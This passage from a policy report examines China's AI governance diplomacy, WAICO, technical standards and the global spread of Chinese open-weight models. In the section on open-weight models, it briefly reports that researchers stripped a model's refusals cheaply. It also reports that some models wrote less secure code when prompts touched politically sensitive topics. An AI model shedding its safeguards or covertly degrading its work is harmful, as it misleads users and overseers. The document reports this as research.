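Both accounts could be accurate, because companies can chase AGI while the government mainly wants productive factories. American policy is similar in some ways, since David Sacks also defines winning by adoption. But the Chinese state has more ways to redirect its companies if it changes its mind, as it might after an American breakthrough. If China stays close behind, it could reach superintelligence a few months after the United States without having planned to race for it.

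China's aims therefore affect what Washington should do with the American lead more than how long the lead lasts. If Beijing isn't racing toward superintelligence, China would give up little by agreeing not to build it, and American haste could push China into the race. If Beijing is racing, Washington would need much better inspection before it slowed down. The case for rules that cause delays of only days or weeks is the same either way. China undoubtedly wants to win the contest for customers, as the United States does.

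## What China gains abroad from its approach to governance

David Sacks measures victory in AI by the share of the world that runs on American technology. Regulation could affect that share, because a country that adopts Chinese rules may find Chinese products easier to approve. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that this is a real threat and that Washington should respond.

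Governments are still working out norms and standards for AI, and Wong and Fedasiuk expect the countries that write them to give their own companies an advantage abroad. If Beijing's approach spreads, Chinese developers will find it easier to export their models, while American developers will face higher costs and awkward political choices. Wong and Fedasiuk think Chinese diplomacy earns goodwill in developing countries even if it is mostly a performance. They want the United States to join the negotiations and shape the rules.

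On this view, a country falls behind by having too little to offer other governments, which is nearly the opposite of the race argument. This view depends on two claims: that China's proposals change what other countries do, and that rules attract customers who would otherwise have chosen American products.

### What China has proposed

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's program of building infrastructure abroad. The initiative calls for countries to respect one another's sovereignty and obey local law. In July 2025 China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which describes AI as an international public good (Xinhua, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Yaqiu Wang points out in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026) that the plan covers privacy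 but not freedom of expression or access to information. A government that censors its citizens can therefore support the plan without ending that censorship.

The plan's 13 proposals include safety tests mutually recognized by countries, a system for sharing threat information, and safety guidelines for open-source developers. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) notes that the plan came out under the name of a Shanghai conference, not directly from the central government, and that nobody had identified a government body to carry it out.

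At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed what became the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On July 16, 2026, China and 28 other countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be based. A council will make decisions and a secretariat will carry them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first of 38 founding members to approve it, and the organization was still preparing to become fully operational (EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026)).

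These texts commit governments to very little:

| Text | What it offers or asks for | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Respect for sovereignty and local law | Nothing, since it is a Chinese proposal |
| UN resolution on building AI capacity, 2024 | Help for developing countries | Nothing binding, since it is a recommendation |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | Shared testing, standards and warnings of threats | Nothing binding |
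| WAICO agreement, 2026 | Training, joint research, and matching the supply of AI with demand | Setting up and running the organization |
| Xi's Shanghai pledges, 2026 | Training places, cooperation centers and a weather warning system | China politically, but not legally |

Neither SESEC nor the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes any requirement that WAICO members adopt Chinese AI rules or limit their own models.

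A Chinese research center estimated that the 37 countries that had joined WAICO by August covered nearly half the world's land and population, though China alone has about 17 percent of the world's people. The members included Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but no European Union country. India, Nigeria, Egypt and Mexico had not joined either, which is an important gap for an organization meant for developing countries. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China finds WAICO more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to set up technology organizations, which were not very successful. But Schaefer is waiting for a broader range of countries to join before calling it a success.

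The day after the signing, Xi opened the 2026 conference, his first appearance there in person. In his *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and cooperation centers with six groups of countries, including the African Union and the Arab League. He also promised to help 30 countries use China's AI weather warning system. If China divided the training places equally among about 130 developing countries, each would get roughly eight a year. The weather system may win more gratitude, because a timely typhoon warning is useful to a government whatever it thinks of Chinese AI law.

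Xi also called for countries to align their "governance rules and technical standards" and for the United Nations to play an important role. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His attendance gave the organization some legitimacy, but he was not endorsing China's controls on speech.

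China has been less willing to back agreements that others drafted. In September 2024 it did not sign the Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. That month it declined to endorse a plan for the ethical use of military AI that dozens of countries supported in Seoul.

### Technical standards

A technical standard can keep a product out of a country once the government writes it into a law or a public tender. Suppose an Asian government bought only chatbots that passed a test modeled on China's. Alibaba could reuse much of the work it did for its filing in China, while an American company would have to start from the beginning.

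The test's content could matter more than the paperwork. Wong and Fedasiuk describe a Chinese government think tank's safety benchmark that includes a "sensitive politics" category, which covers territorial sovereignty, history and major national policies. An American model that answered a question about Taiwan even-handedly might lose points on such a test. Its developer would then have to change the answer or give up the sale.

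The leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic group that includes China, Russia, India and several Central Asian countries, have agreed to work on coordinating AI rules and technical standards. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* quotes the clause, which begins with respect for national sovereignty, so each member can keep its own rules. The agreement does not require an Indian ministry, for example, to use a Chinese test.

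China's 2025 plan also sends much of the work on standards to international bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, where experts from other countries take part. Its proposal for mutual recognition of safety tests may be more important. If two governments accept each other's tests, a model that passes in one country does not have to be tested again in the other. This would help Chinese companies in countries that joined such an arrangement. American companies could benefit from a similar one, but the federal government would first need a test that foreign regulators would trust.

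A country could gain more influence by shaping standards for AI agents, because agents made by different companies will need ways to communicate. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America heard participants at the 2026 conference discuss whether agents from different countries could work together, and under whose standards. Once many companies have built products around one method, changing it is expensive. But a popular product can establish a method without diplomacy, so the companies with the most customers may have more influence over the standards than WAICO.

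### Laws that resemble China's

Vietnam is a good place to look for legal borrowing from China because it has a one-party government, joined WAICO soon after the signing, and has a new AI law. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2024) compared Vietnamese internet rules, which require sharing information with the authorities on request, to an online identification scheme that Beijing had announced earlier that year. The article added that this was not the first time Hanoi had imitated Beijing's internet regulation.

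Vietnam's AI law is weaker evidence. The country's science minister said that people must make the final decisions on matters important to society, and that AI can't develop freely "outside of a legal framework", according to Tech Policy Press' *Vietnam’s New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control*. European lawmakers could have said the same. The law bases liability on fault, which differs from the European approach but does not point to China in particular.

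MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam’s AI Law signal a new model of AI governance* gives a domestic reason for the law. Vietnam competes with Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand for high-tech investment, and a formal law makes the country more predictable for investors such as Nvidia and Qualcomm. A government that already controls speech can also want control over chatbots without China's example. To show that Vietnam borrowed from China, a researcher would need to find a distinctive provision in both countries' rules, such as a filing requirement for services that can mobilize society, and evidence that Vietnamese drafters took it from the Chinese text.

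Chinese companies might not benefit even if another country copied a clause from China's AI rules. Vietnam and China both claim the Paracel and Spratly islands. If Vietnam copied China's ban on content that undermines national unity, a chatbot trained to support Beijing's territorial claims could break Vietnamese law. A Chinese developer would have experience building political filters, but it would need a different list of forbidden answers for Vietnam, just as an American developer would.

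### Models that carry their limits with them

Open-weight models are the most direct route of influence because they can spread Chinese content controls without any foreign government passing a law. To pass the filing, a Chinese developer has to train the model itself to give politically acceptable answers. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, they include the effects of that training.

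Ugandan developers built a chatbot by adapting Alibaba's Qwen-3. According to the China Media Project, a research group cited by Yaqiu Wang, the chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. The softened criticism is harder to attribute to Qwen-3, because the material used to adapt the model could also have caused it. Three European assessments found that Chinese models distorted information about Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

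Users can remove some of these limits. The China Media Project found that some companies offering DeepSeek abroad had tried, sometimes unsuccessfully, to remove its bias in favor of the Communist Party, while others had not tried. Refusals are probably the easiest part to change. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarizes a test in which researchers cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open model from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400. But that test concerned the model's safeguards, not political censorship.

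A developer can notice a refusal and train the model to answer. Missing facts and slanted accounts are harder to correct, because the developer has to know that something is wrong and supply a better answer. Bot Mutiny also reports research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure computer code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. Few customers would think to test for that. The insecure code could be an accidental result of political training, so it does not prove sabotage.

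These limits matter more for some uses than others. A chatbot that handles hotel refunds rarely has to discuss Tiananmen Square, but a school tutor or a search engine might have to every day. A company has little reason to spend money correcting answers its customers will never ask for.

### How widely people use Chinese models

At the end of 2022, American developers accounted for more than 60 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. In 2025 China's share was 44.2 percent and America's 27.9 percent, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, which counts downloads in the first year after a model's creation. A Stanford study covered by The Decoder found a narrower gap, with 17.1 percent for China and 15.8 percent for the United States between August 2024 and August 2025. The House chairmen's report of November 2026 puts China's share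 at 41 percent over the preceding year, Bot Mutiny reports. The two comparisons with the United States use different methods, but both put China ahead.

Downloads are a poor measure of use because an automated system may download the same model thousands of times, and one downloaded copy can serve millions of people. Airbnb told House investigators that each day, customized Qwen models on American servers handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts and summarize roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). That comes to about 120 million tasks a year, and Airbnb has paid Alibaba nothing for the models. Brookings points out that American companies still earn far more from AI models than Chinese companies do, because they sell access to theirs.

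The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party fear a repeat of the Huawei case. Small American phone companies bought Huawei's equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Some developers' new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

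The chairmen's own evidence on switching is less alarming. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, so the whole group could have cost as little as $125,000. It estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Downloaded models would also keep working if China cut off access to new ones, although they would soon fall behind.

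Tracing the models may be harder than replacing them. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Because they worry about China, the two chairmen, both Republicans, have proposed a new rule under which American companies would give buyers an "AI bill of materials" listing the models in a product.

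### Price, trust and safety

American companies' use of Chinese models suggests that China's influence comes from its products rather than its rules. Airbnb and DoorDash use these models even though the United States has not joined WAICO or copied the 2023 Measures. The House investigation attributed adoption to cost, customization and near-frontier performance, and found that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones. USCC also credits low prices and open release for the global spread of Chinese AI.

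The timing supports the same explanation. Meta's Llama was the most downloaded family of language models until September 2025, when Qwen overtook it. China's governance initiative was almost two years old by then, so it can't explain the change alone. Chinese infrastructure probably also helps in developing countries, where Chinese companies have built many of the data centers and mobile networks and often sell AI as part of a larger deal.

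Rules could still matter more to governments than to companies, because a minister choosing a national system must consider politics as well as price. But politics can also count against China. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, doubts that Beijing would put its promises of cultural diversity ahead of its political preferences. Costigan cites Taiwan, which is developing its own language model to reduce its dependence on Chinese data and models. Vietnam's technology industry has also attracted foreign investment by offering companies an alternative to China. A company that distrusts the Chinese government and rejects its approach to regulation can still use Qwen, because running the model on its own servers keeps its data at home.

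China's talk of safety may win trust if other countries think it is sincere. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that the Shanghai speech contains Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. Arcesati is not sure that he means the same thing by this as AI safety researchers do, because Chinese officials also use "control" to mean political control and a preference for domestic technology.

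Some evidence suggests that the concern is more than diplomacy. Xi had warned a Politburo study session in January about losing control of future technologies, and he gave AI safety more attention than usual at a national science conference a few days before the Shanghai speech. He was addressing Chinese officials, and such speeches do little to impress foreign governments. In September the country's AI regulator also flagged loss of control and biological risks, according to a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026).

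Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks Chinese leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged, and now have reason to take it more seriously, though Lu leaves open whether they will act. China still places only modest requirements on the models themselves, and Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, ten days after Xi's speech (Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*). A government focused mainly on preventing misuse might have stopped the release. The likeliest explanation is that Beijing worries about dangerous AI but also wants the foreign customers that open models bring.

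### What refusing global rules costs the United States

Fifty-eight countries, including China, France and India, supported the Paris summit's statement, but Vance and Britain declined to sign it (Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*). In early 2026, neither the United States nor China joined a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain. Wong and Fedasiuk criticize Washington for treating international involvement as a restriction on its sovereignty.

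Refusing to endorse the texts has saved American developers almost no time, because the texts would not have delayed any models. The main benefit is political, since officials avoid endorsing language that critics could later use to demand binding rules. If such rules do appear, staying out will protect American companies only at home. A company that sells chatbots in Indonesia has to follow Indonesian law, whether or not American diplomats helped write the standard that law is based on.

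The commercial cost of refusal also looks small so far, because there is little sign that Chinese standards or laws borrowed from China are keeping American models out of foreign markets. That cost could grow if governments start requiring Chinese-style tests in public tenders. The United States can reduce this risk at little expense by taking part in standards work, which it can do without joining WAICO or accepting limits on its own developers.

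The greater harm from refusal may be to safety. In The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo argues that no guardrails can work globally without the Chinese government and Chinese companies, and that American policy toward China has blocked progress toward such guardrails. Washington could test Beijing's sincerity by taking up specific parts of the 2025 plan, such as sharing information about threats. If China then refused to share anything useful, other governments would learn how seriously to take its proposals.

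To win customers abroad, the United States probably needs better offers more than different rules. The House chairmen want a national effort to build American open-weight models, and the US government has announced a "Tech Corps" of volunteers to promote American AI abroad and help people use it. Deregulation at home would do much less to attract customers. For example, if Congress overrode California's safety law, a paid American model would not become any cheaper for a hospital in Nairobi that could use a Qwen model for free.
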